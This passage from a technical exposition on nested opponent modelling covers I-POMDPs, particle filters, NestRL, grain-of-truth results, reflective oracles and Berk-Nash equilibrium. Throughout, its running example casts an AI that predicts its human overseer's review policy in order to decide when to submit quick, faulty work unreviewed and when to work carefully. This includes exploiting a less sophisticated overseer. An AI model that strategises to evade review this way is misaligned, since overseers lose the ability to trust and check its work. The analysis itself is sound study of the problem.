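Solving a model of the overseer gives the AI a rule that maps her observations to her actions. An I-POMDP with a finite list of models is therefore a form of type-based reasoning in which each intentional type above level 0 contains its own list of types.

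### The tiger game with two players

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the method by adding a second player to the tiger game. Each player can listen or open a door, with the same payoffs as before, and hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. A listening player also hears either a creak from one of the doors or silence, which correctly indicates what the other player did 90% of the time. If either player opens a door, the tiger's position is random in the next round. Neither player's action affects the other's immediate payoff, but opening a door can make everything the other has heard useless.

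The modeller is at level 1. It knows the other player's frame but not the probability that player gives to the tiger being on the left, although in the simplest case it knows that this probability starts at 0.5, the same as its own. It solves the other player's POMDP and finds that a player with even odds listens. It then predicts what the other player will hear. If the tiger is on the left, the other player hears a growl on the left with probability 0.85 and raises its probability for the left to 0.85. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.5, so the probability that it is there and the other player hears it correctly is $0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$. The probability that the tiger is on the left and the other player mishears is $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$.

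Now the modeller itself hears a growl on the left and no creak.

| Where the tiger is | Other player's probability for "left" | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows of the last column add up to 0.85, the modeller's new probability that the tiger is on the left. The first and third rows add up to 0.745, the modeller's probability that the other player also thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left. The modeller can infer something about this belief without observing it because both players were listening to the same tiger. If both listen again and the modeller gets the same signals, its probability that the other player has heard two growls on the left is about 0.70. After two such growls, the other player would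 believe with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, which is enough for it to open the right-hand door on a last move.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi measured what the nested model adds by comparing it with a level-0 model, in which the other player always listens with probability 0.8 and opens each door with probability 0.1. These are the probabilities for a player on its last move whose belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, since it opens a door only if its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

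Suppose three moves remain and the modeller starts with no idea what the other player believes. It listens and hears a growl on the left and no creak. The nested model now predicts that the other player will listen with probability 0.966, open the right-hand door with probability 0.025 and open the left-hand door with probability 0.009. The noise model's prediction is still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The nested model does better because it tracks the other player's belief and accounts for how many moves that player has left.

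This makes the modeller's own evidence more valuable. Under the noise model, the other player has a 20% chance of opening a door in the next round, so the modeller's belief of 0.85 falls to 0.78 before it hears anything more. Under the nested model, the chance is 3.4% and the belief falls only to about 0.84. A creak also suggests that the tiger may have moved and that the other player, now knowing nothing about where it is, will listen for the next two rounds. Two growls from the same side are then enough for the modeller to open the opposite door, even if it started out believing the tiger was behind that door.

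With one move left, the two models give the modeller the same expected payoff. With two or three moves left, the nested model gives a higher one, though still lower than a player would expect alone. These are the payoffs the modeller expects on the assumption that the other player is at level 0 and has the frame the modeller ascribes to it.

### What nesting costs

Every intentional model of the other agent is a planning problem that the modeller has to solve before it can plan for itself. Suppose a level-3 AI has ten models of its overseer. Each of these contains ten models of the AI, and each of those contains ten level-0 models of the overseer, so the AI has 1,000 level-0 problems to solve. With at most $M$ models at each level and $l$ levels, the modeller has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a million for six levels with ten models each.

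The individual problems are also hard. Solving a POMDP with a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. With an infinite number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case. I-POMDPs have the same worst-case difficulty.

Søndberg-Jeppesen, Jensen and Zeng (2013), in *Opponent Modeling in a PGM framework*, represent the nesting as a *type tree*. In their games, each player has a private scoring rule. If there are three possible rules, a player's tree has three branches for the rule her opponent might have, and each of these has three more for the rule he might think she has. The program solves the nine problems at the ends of the branches, then the three above them, then her own. In one example, she gives the opponent's three possible rules probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. She thinks he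 would give her true rule a probability of 0.6, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on which rule he has. On average, she expects him to give her true rule a probability of $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.29$. The tree stays the same size if the players see each other's moves, but if the moves are hidden, an exact tree grows exponentially with the length of the game.

A short list of models also leaves out most of the possibilities. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number. A level-1 belief needs a curve over all the values that number could take for the other player, with one curve for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves, and a curve can have any shape, so there is no limit to the number of parameters needed to describe one. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) proves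 that a general belief at level 2 or above fails to assign a probability to some lower-level beliefs. A designer has to restrict the beliefs before a program can use them.

### Approximating nested beliefs by sampling

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz replace the full belief with a random sample. An ordinary *particle filter* represents a belief by a set of guesses about the state, called particles. After each action and observation, it updates each particle to a possible next state, weights it by how well it predicts the observation, and resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, so that states that fit the evidence appear more often.

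Each particle in the *interactive particle filter* contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief may itself be a set of particles. The filter solves the model to predict the other agent's action and copies the particle once for each observation that agent might make. It then updates the belief in each copy, running another particle filter if that belief is itself nested. The weight of a copy is the probability of the other agent's observation times the probability of the modeller's own. In the tiger game, two particles at even odds become four copies, whose weights give the same 0.85 as the full calculation. The filter's belief approaches the exact one as the number of particles grows.

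They compared the filter with a method that spreads a regular grid over the possible beliefs. The second test was a maintenance problem in which two agents run a machine that can break down. The table gives the time for one belief update with 1,000 particles or grid points.

| Problem | Level | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 0.33 seconds | 1 minute 25 seconds |
| Tiger | 2 | 11 minutes 41 seconds | 77 minutes 3 seconds |
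| Maintenance | 1 | 0.93 seconds | 3 minutes 28 seconds |
| Maintenance | 2 | 8 minutes 27 seconds | 56 minutes 22 seconds |

The experiments ran on a Pentium IV, so the ratios between running times are more informative than the times themselves. The filter was over 200 times faster than the grid at level 1 but less than 7 times faster at level 2. Going from level 1 to level 2 made the filter more than 500 times slower on the maintenance problem and more than 2,000 times slower on the tiger game. Sampling reduces the computation at each level, but a filter with 1,000 particles at each of two levels still has to process a million particles.

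In a larger test with 36 physical states, a drone searched for a target that might move away. One level-1 update with 1,000 particles took about 5 seconds, while one level-2 update with only 200 particles took about 11 minutes. The grid method could not run at level 2.

Planning further ahead also takes more computation. In the tiger game, three actions and six possible observations mean that each belief leads to 18 new ones at the next step, and there are more than 100,000 by the fifth step. Even at level 1, the program ran out of memory when planning five moves ahead. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz then had it consider only a sample of the possible observations, and it could plan seven moves ahead in about 12 minutes. Sampling helped the drone less because it had only three possible observations, and the sample usually included most of them. Planning four moves ahead took two hours.

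They also proved a limit on how much payoff the approximation can lose, but only for level 1. For the tiger game with three moves and 1,000 particles, the limit is 77.6, while the largest loss they observed was 2.8. At higher levels, a small error in the other agent's estimated belief can completely change its predicted action, and they found no useful limit.

### Learning the levels in advance

Researchers still regard the amount of computation that nesting requires as the main obstacle. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) criticises sampling methods for I-POMDPs because they had been tested only on simple games with discrete states. One paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids nesting by representing all the agents' beliefs as a single point in a geometric space and tracking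 how that point moves. This makes it easier to consider many agents at once, but it covers only agents' beliefs about the world, not their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Other projects keep the interactive state but change what goes into it. *ToMCAT* (2025), on agents working in teams, lets the model of a teammate be any representation of private information, including a prediction of future behaviour. *AutoToM* (2025) uses interactive states to answer questions about what one agent thinks another believes. Its method works at any level of nesting in principle, and the agents in a question can't react to the answer. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports some attempts to build recursive reasoning into language models, but calls this a continuing challenge because the models' internal workings are opaque.

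*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains the levels one after another instead of solving them. It uses a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players have to make one of three dishes together without communicating. The level-0 policies are fixed and ignore the partner, and level-1 partners learn to adapt to them. *NestRL* then freezes the level-1 partners and trains a level-2 robot against them. The robot never calculates a nested belief, because a neural network summarises the history for it.

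Freezing each level prevents the players from developing private signals. When Biswas and colleagues trained players together in the usual way, the players succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones. A frozen partner still adapts during a game, but it does so by a fixed rule, so it counts as a single type. The robot only has to find out which type it is facing.

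With new level-1 partners, the robot succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 63% when the same network had trained only against level-0 policies. Five other methods also improved with nested training, one from 35% to 92%. This is good evidence that the training partners matter more than the design of the network. But the new partners came from the same training procedure as the old ones, so the test does not show how the robot would do with a partner at level 2 or above.

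Level-1 partners learned to wait until the other player had chosen a dish. The level-2 robot learned that its partners wait, so it chose first in about 80% of episodes, and its partner usually followed.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play with the robot and with PACE, a rival method trained against fixed partners. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 robot and 52.0% with PACE. Only the level-2 robot's results improved across episodes. Level-1 partners therefore seem to be a useful substitute for people in this game, though the study doesn't show that people reason at level 1. The person and the robot also shared one goal, so the person had no reason to resist being led. Biswas and colleagues leave games with partly conflicting goals to future work, and they don't model partners at level 3 or above.

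### An opponent at the same level or above

A level-$l$ agent's intentional models only cover opponents up to level $l-1$. Suppose a level-3 AI meets a level-3 overseer in the game tabulated earlier. The AI expects her to accept, as a level-2 overseer would, so it works quickly. She expects quick work and reviews it, so the AI gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got from careful work.

The AI may also misjudge the overseer. If its list contains overseers at levels 0, 1 and 2, only the level-0 overseer would have reviewed the submission, so the AI concludes with certainty that its overseer pays no attention to how it reasons, even though she predicted its choice exactly.

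Adding a level-3 overseer to the list would fix this case, but it would make the AI a level-4 agent, and the overseer could be at level 4 too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that a finitely nested agent can fail against a more sophisticated opponent, and they trace the difficulty to self-reference, as in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A subintentional model can sometimes predict an overseer whose level is missing from the list. In this game, "always reviews" predicts the level-3 overseer correctly, but it doesn't include why she reviews, so it can't predict what she would do if she changed her mind about the AI.

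An agent can at least notice that its models are failing. Søndberg-Jeppesen and colleagues add a model of an opponent that acts at random. If the opponent does something that every other model had ruled out, only the random model remains. Bayes' rule still works, but the agent then cannot usefully predict what the opponent will do next.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) also give the agent a defensive policy for opponents it can't model. The agent compares the behaviour it observes with the behaviour its models predict. If the two differ too much, it concludes that it faces such an opponent, stops planning from its beliefs, and switches to the defensive policy. This policy lowers the opponent's payoff from exploiting the agent, for example by quitting the game even when that lowers the agent's own payoff. In a bargaining game and a zero-sum game, the method reduced exploitation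 by opponents with deeper models and led to more equal outcomes. A deeper opponent can also model this check and try to stay just below its threshold, but Alon and colleagues argue that this limits how far it can exploit the agent.

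## Whether agents that model each other can both be right

In an I-POMDP with finite levels, two agents can't both have an accurate model of the other's reasoning, because each would have to be at a higher level than the other. They might still predict each other's actions correctly, since different ways of reasoning can lead to the same behaviour. This depends on the game, on how exactly they optimise and on whether they ever act at random.

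### When learning leads to correct predictions

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves the main positive result. Its players repeat one game forever and see all past actions. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the strategies the others might follow, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. If every player's beliefs are compatible with the others' actual strategies, all of them eventually predict the rest of the game accurately. Their play also comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. The earlier guarantee for HBA's product posterior extends the theorem's result about prediction.

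"Compatible" here means *absolute continuity*, which requires a player to give positive probability to every event that has a positive probability of happening. This includes events that only an infinite record could confirm, such as "she eventually stops reviewing". The simplest way to meet the condition is a *grain of truth*, which means giving the others' actual strategies some positive probability $w$, however small. The player then gives every event at least $w$ times its true probability, which is positive whenever the true probability is.

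A player can meet the condition without a grain of truth. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin before the first submission and then reviews either everything or nothing. An AI lists only "always reviews" and "always accepts", and gives each a probability of one half. It hasn't listed her strategy, which includes the coin toss, but it gives every possible course of events the correct probability.

Accurate prediction is sometimes possible even when absolute continuity fails. Suppose the overseer reviews each submission with probability 0.2, and the AI's prior is spread evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The AI then gives probability zero to a long-run rate of exactly 0.2, although that rate is certain to occur. Its forecasts still approach 0.2 because her review probability is fixed. Accurate prediction is much harder to achieve when she is also learning about the AI.

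### Two lists that must contain each other

The AI's policy is its best response to its list of overseer types, and the overseer's policy is her best response to her list of AI types. For both to have a grain of truth, each list must include the other agent's policy, which depends on the other agent's list. Adding a type to the AI's list may change the AI's policy. The overseer's list may then need a new type too, which may change her policy in turn. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

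Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example in which each player's list of possible types includes the other's actual policy. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each type on the list cooperates until a particular round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. There is one type for each possible round, plus one that defects only if the other player does. Whatever their prior over these types, a player who believes that the other is one of them will cooperate until a defection seems likely enough and then defect forever, which is also a policy on the list.

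Once tit-for-tat is added to the list of types, a player's best response may no longer be on the list. A player who has defected and been punished may be facing tit-for-tat, which would forgive it if it cooperated, or a type that never forgives. It may be worth cooperating once more as a test and giving up if the punishment continues, but no listed type behaves this way. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

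### A contradiction in matching pennies

In some games, two agents that model each other with finite lists of deterministic types can't both be right. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they don't. Suppose both players are deterministic and care only about the current round. Suppose also that each has a finite list of deterministic types for the other, which includes the other's true type.

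1. A deterministic type predicts one action with certainty. If the prediction is wrong, Bayes' rule reduces the type's probability to zero for good. The true type is never wrong, so it always remains.
2. A list of $n$ types can therefore lose at most $n-1$ of them. After some round, neither list loses any more, which means that every remaining type predicts correctly in every round. From then on, both players know what the other will do.
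3. Each plays a best response to a correct prediction, so the matcher wins every round and so does the mismatcher. This is impossible, so at least one of the lists did not contain the true type.

The contradiction also comes quickly. In every round, at least one type still on a list must be wrong, because otherwise both players would win. If each list starts with ten types, the two lists can lose at most 18 types between them while each still has one left, so by the end of the nineteenth round at least one player has seen every type on its list fail.

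An infinite list of types doesn't avoid the problem, provided that it gives the true type a positive probability. As play continues, the total prior probability of the types that have survived so far but will fail later shrinks towards zero, and eventually falls below that of the true type. Each player then gives the other's actual action a probability above one half and responds to it correctly, so again both would have to win.

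The same argument applies to the AI and its overseer if neither looks beyond the current round. If the AI knew the overseer's choice, it would work quickly when she was going to accept and carefully when she was going to review. If she knew the AI's choice, she would review quick work and accept careful work, so no pair of actions suits both of them.

### Games in which both can be right

The difficulty disappears if the players want to coordinate. In the earlier coordination game, both players get 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and less if they differ. Suppose each player considers only two types for the other, "always A" and "always B". A player prefers A if the other is more likely than not to choose it. If both priors favour A, both players choose A in the first round, rule out "always B" and continue with A. Each does exactly what the other expects. The same happens with B if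 both priors favour B, although the players then get only 3 each.

If one prior favours A and the other B, however, the players choose differently in the first round. Each then switches to what the other just did, so their choices differ again. After two rounds both lists are empty. The lists contain the truth only if the players start with similar expectations.

Any Nash equilibrium provides a solution of this kind if each player lists only the other's equilibrium strategy. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) call such solutions trivial because the players needn't learn anything.

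The running case also has such solutions if both parties plan ahead. Suppose every fault comes to light at the end of the round and both parties discount later rounds by a factor of 0.9 per round. The AI works quickly on every seventh submission, and the overseer accepts everything. If either departs from this arrangement, both switch permanently to the single-round equilibrium, in which the AI randomly works quickly one time in five and the overseer randomly reviews one time in three. Just after a quick submission, the AI expects a total of 21.02 from keeping to the arrangement and 21 from working quickly again. When a quick submission is due, the overseer expects a total loss of 9.6 from accepting it and 10 from reviewing it. So neither gains by departing, and each can predict the other perfectly. But the arrangement has to be on both lists from the start, and the theory doesn't explain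 how two strangers would both come to expect it.

### Simulating an opponent that simulates you

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes an early version of the impossibility argument by the economist Ken Binmore. He imagined the players as Turing machines, or idealised computers, that exchange complete descriptions of their programs before the game. Either machine could predict the other by running its program. But if both try this, each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and so on for ever, so neither makes a move. A machine can therefore predict another perfectly only if it isn't also playing against it.

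More computing power doesn't remove the problem. Fallenstein and colleagues consider giving both machines a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever finish. A machine with this device can predict an ordinary machine but can't in general predict another machine that has one.

Binmore's machines have to predict each other perfectly before they move. John Nachbar, in work published between 1997 and 2005, asked whether players could instead learn to predict each other from experience. He considered repeated games that meet two conditions. No player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does, and each player could guarantee itself more by choosing after the opponent than by committing to an action first. Wyeth and colleagues summarise his result as showing that no set of strategies can have all four of these properties:

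- *Learnability:* each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry:* if a strategy is in the set, so are simple variants of it, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
- *Purity:* for each random strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- *Consistency:* each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

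Matching pennies shows roughly why these conflict. Suppose a player's nearly best response is in the set. Purity adds a deterministic strategy that resembles it, and symmetry adds an opponent who beats that deterministic strategy in every round. The player would have to be able to learn to predict this opponent too. It would then stop losing, which contradicts the opponent winning every round.

This version of the theorem does not apply to the AI and its overseer. The AI can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 by working carefully, and the overseer can hold it to 2 by reviewing everything, so choosing second does not raise the payoff the AI can guarantee. The argument from matching pennies still applies to them if they consider only the current round.

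### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's result restricts which strategies the players consider possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, put no restriction on the players' priors or on how they learn. They assume four things instead:

- Before the game starts, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution. All the players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
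- The players then repeat the game for ever and see all past actions.
- A player's forecasts depend only on this shared record, because its own payoffs reveal nothing about anybody else's.
- After every history, each player chooses a strategy that exactly maximises its expected payoff given its forecasts. It may care about the future as little or as much as it likes, as long as it discounts later rounds.

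Foster and Young say that a player learns to predict if the average squared difference between its forecasts and the other players' actual action probabilities goes to zero. This definition allows occasional bad forecasts. Yet in some games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. Foster and Young conclude that forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

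The argument is easiest to follow for players who consider only the current round. Suppose accepted quick work is worth $3+\omega$ to the AI, where $\omega$ is a random number between −0.1 and 0.1. The AI has a reason to choose at random only if its two actions are exactly tied, which happens when the forecast chance of a review is

$$r = \frac{1+\omega}{3+\omega}.$$

After ten rounds with two actions each, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible records, so the AI can make at most that many different forecasts at that point. Each forecast produces a tie for only one value of $\omega$, and the chance that $\omega$ is one of those values is zero, however many rounds have passed. So the AI practically never randomises, and by the same reasoning neither does the overseer. If both forecasts were nearly right, each agent's definite action would be a correct response to the other's, which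 is impossible in this game.

Foster and Young credit this argument to James Jordan, who used it in 1993 for short-sighted players. Their theorem extends the conclusion to players who plan ahead, even if they correctly infer what every past action reveals about each other's payoffs. Such players' forecasts approach an equilibrium, but an equilibrium is an average over all the opponents a player might face, and the real opponent almost never behaves like that average.

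Long-run averages may not reveal the players' failure to predict each other. In matching pennies, two players using fictitious play, who each respond to the other's past frequencies, end up showing heads about half the time. Each forecasts heads with a probability close to one half, which the average seems to confirm. But past play determines each player's next choice, so an opponent who understood the rule could win every round. Similarly, a company that checked only whether an AI had predicted its overseer's average review rate could easily overestimate how well the AI modelled her.

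### What changes when a premise fails

Exact optimality is the most fragile of these premises. If the AI accepts any choice with an expected payoff within 0.05 of the best, it can act at random whenever it thinks the probability of a review is between about 0.32 and 0.35, rather than only at exactly one third. An overseer with the same tolerance can act at random when she thinks the probability of a fault is between 0.19 and 0.21. Both can then stay close to the random equilibrium even if their options don't have exactly equal payoffs, and each can have the other's behaviour on its list of types. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that they would learn to behave this way.

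Random play also removes the contradiction if the payoffs are known exactly. The AI needs only the type "reviews one third of submissions at random", and the overseer needs only the type "works quickly one time in five at random". But if the AI expects a review exactly one third of the time, it does equally well by always working quickly, so its payoff gives it no reason to keep to one time in five. The overseer's review rate makes sense only if the AI does keep to it.

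The players may also differ in sophistication. In matching pennies, a player that has fictitious play on its list can calculate the next move of an opponent who uses it, and so win every round. Only the more sophisticated player is right, and it gains at the other's expense, as the AI did earlier once it had the reasoning overseer on its list.

### Equilibrium in interactive POMDPs

*On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) extends the theorem from repeated games to I-POMDPs, where agents see different things and get only noisy signals. If the agents' initial beliefs meet a condition much like absolute continuity, their behaviour comes close to a *subjective* equilibrium in finite time and reaches it in the limit. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, and what it observes agrees with them.

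A subjective equilibrium allows mistaken beliefs about anything that never happens, such as an overseer's reaction to faults that a careful AI never makes. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also found it hard to construct initial beliefs that were both natural and met the condition, and they took this as a reason to doubt the use of equilibria to guide decisions in such games.

In the one-submission game used to illustrate strategy levels, an AI and an overseer who are both above level 0 cannot both be right about each other. The AI works carefully if it expects a review and quickly if it expects acceptance. The overseer reviews if they expect quick work and accepts if they expect careful work. So if the AI predicts the overseer's choice correctly, it does the opposite of what the overseer expected.

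### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues avoided Binmore's problem by imagining a device that tells a program what another program will do without running it. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

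This last rule prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case where the rule allows a random answer.

An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. If $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected payoffs of the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

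$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}.$$

This exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it does, and acts on the answer.

Suppose the AI and the overseer both choose this way, for a single submission. If the oracle's answer to the AI always favoured quick work, its answer to the overseer would have to favour a review. But if she always reviewed, the AI would do better to work carefully, so the first answer would be wrong. Every other pair of definite answers fails in a similar way. The only consistent answers are random, with "work quickly" one time in five and "review" one time in three. At those rates each player does equally well with either action, so the oracle can answer at random.

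These are the equilibrium rates for a single round. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Neither agent has to decide to randomise, because the randomness comes from the oracle.

### A set that contains its own best responses

An agent in a repeated interaction also has to learn which strategy the other is using. Leike and colleagues considered the set of all strategies a program can follow with access to one particular reflective oracle. This includes every strategy an ordinary program can follow. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller proof, because the earlier work concentrated on a different kind of learner and did not completely solve the original problem.

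The construction has three steps:

1. Every strategy in the set corresponds to a program, and programs can be put in a numbered list. Some programs never finish for certain inputs, and the oracle then supplies action probabilities for them.
2. An agent can give every strategy on this list a positive prior probability. The forecast that results is itself in the set, because a program with the oracle can calculate it as accurately as needed.
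3. A best response to that forecast is in the set too. The agent needs only to know which of its actions has the higher expected payoff, and the oracle can answer that question even if the payoffs are tied.

Each agent's list therefore includes the other's best response with positive probability, so both have a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that their play in a repeated game with known payoffs comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, agents who care little about the future end up choosing at random between heads and tails, with about equal probability.

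Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. The set lacks Nachbar's purity property because it contains a strategy that, in round $t$, asks the oracle what program number $t$ would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is one of the numbered programs, so in its own round it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes. The result is also consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, because the construction doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs and because the oracle influences the agents' forecasts enough to make two actions tie exactly. The agents need such ties to be right about each other, and with ordinary forecasts and continuous payoffs a tie has probability zero.

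In an unknown game, a grain of truth may not be enough, because a Bayesian agent may never risk an action that could do permanent harm, such as provoking a person who might retaliate for ever. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one. However, the guarantee compares an agent's payoff with the best it could get from its present position, so an agent that has provoked permanent retaliation still meets the standard if it then does as well as it still can.

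### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply the same oracles to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent has beliefs about whole "universes", which include its own behaviour as well as everyone else's. It predicts its own next action the same way it predicts what it will observe. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents have a grain of truth and can therefore predict each other consistently, with no limit on the levels of reasoning.

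Correct predictions no longer lead to a Nash equilibrium in the usual sense when an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If two copies of one program play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can reason that the other will make the same choice, so both cooperate. In a Nash equilibrium, both would defect. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents approach an equilibrium that accounts for these beliefs about similarity.

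A prior that favours simple universes also favours universes with similar agents, because two similar programs take less information to describe than two unrelated ones. This makes sense for two copies of a model. But an AI with this prior would also start out expecting its human overseer to resemble it more than the evidence so far justified, and it would need to observe her to correct this.

### Who could share an oracle

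These constructions need far more than a finite type set. The set of strategies is infinite, and no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce successive guesses that approach the right answers, but the program never indicates when its guesses are good enough to use.

The agents must also all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real players, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. In the coordination game, one reflective oracle leads both players to A, and another leads both to B. If the AI consults the first and the overseer consults the second, the AI chooses A, the overseer chooses B, and both predictions are wrong. A shared oracle therefore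 serves much the same purpose as an agreement made in advance, which an AI meeting an unfamiliar overseer doesn't have.

Without a shared oracle, the AI could still be right about the overseer. Whichever oracle it used, its list would include every strategy an ordinary program can follow, so it could learn to predict any overseer whose behaviour such a program could reproduce. The overseer would have no comparable list that included the AI's strategy.

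## When the true type is not in the set

Two agents that model each other often can't both have the other's true behaviour on their lists of types, so an AI with a short list of overseer types has to allow that the real overseer may not be on it. Albrecht and colleagues warn that posterior beliefs "are no measure of truth". The posterior only compares the listed types, so if all of them are wrong, one can still receive nearly all of the probability.

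### Which wrong type wins

Suppose the overseer takes action $b$ with a fixed probability $p(b)$, whatever the AI does. The usual measure of how far a type's predictions are from her behaviour is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$D(\theta)=\sum_b p(b)\,\ln\frac{p(b)}{\pi(b,\theta)}.$$

A type's divergence is zero if the type predicts her exactly, and it grows as the predictions get worse. In each round, the log odds between two types change on average by the difference between their divergences. With enough rounds, the product posterior therefore concentrates on the type with the smallest divergence, even if that type is badly wrong. The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this in 1966.

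A tie between two types leads to stranger behaviour. Suppose one type on the AI's list reviews at a rate of 0.2 and the other at 0.8, while the overseer really reviews half of all submissions at random. The two types are equally far from the truth, so one might expect the odds to stay near even. But each review multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 type by 4, and each acceptance divides them by 4. The log-odds therefore move up or down by $\ln 4$, about 1.39, as if on the toss of a coin. After 100 rounds their typical distance from zero is

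$$\sqrt{100}\times\ln 4\approx 13.9,$$

which means odds of about a million to one. The AI reaches such odds if the overseer has reviewed 45 submissions and accepted 55. There is about a 76% chance that after 100 rounds the AI gives more than 99% to one of the two wrong types.

The AI's forecast was exactly right before it saw anything, because even odds between 0.2 and 0.8 give a 50% chance of a review. Its observations made the forecast worse. The type it favours can also change. If the AI is nearly certain of one type at round 100, there is more than a one-in-four chance that it will favour the other at round 400. These changes become rarer but never stop, and between them the AI is nearly always confident.

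With the usual payoffs, quick work is worth 1.5 against this overseer and careful work is worth 2. Whenever she has accepted more submissions than she has reviewed, the AI favours the 0.2 type and works quickly, so it loses 0.5 per round. If it favours the 0.8 type, it works carefully and loses nothing, although its forecast is just as wrong.

The sum posterior does better here because both types' totals grow at the same rate, so the forecast stays near 0.5. This advantage depends on the symmetry of the example. If the overseer's real rate were 0.3, the sum posterior would forecast 0.43 and the AI would work carefully, even though quick work would be worth slightly more.

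Now suppose her real rate is 0.45. The divergence is 0.16 for the 0.2 type and 0.30 for the 0.8 type, so the product posterior settles permanently on the 0.2 type. The AI then always works quickly and gets 1.65 per round instead of 2. The 0.8 type would have led to the better choice, but the posterior ranks types by how well they predict her. The same thing happens at any real rate between one third and one half.

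### When the overseer responds to the AI

The problem gets worse if the overseer responds to the AI, because the AI's work then affects which wrong type fits her best, and that type affects how the AI works.

Suppose hasty work usually looks hasty, so the overseer reviews 45% of quick submissions and 10% of careful ones. The AI still considers only two types, with fixed review rates of 0.2 and 0.8. If the AI works carefully, she accepts most submissions without review, so it concludes that she is the 0.2 type and switches to quick work. She then reviews 45% of submissions, which is still closer to 0.2 than to 0.8, so the AI becomes more certain that she is the 0.2 type and keeps working quickly. It expects to earn 2.4 per round but earns 1.65 on average, while careful work would have earned 2.

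*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) gives a general account of stable wrong beliefs like this one. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs give probability only to the models on the player's list that diverge least from what happens when everyone plays these strategies. Esponda and Pouzo show that, under certain conditions, if the behaviour of players who learn by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which every player's beliefs are correct.

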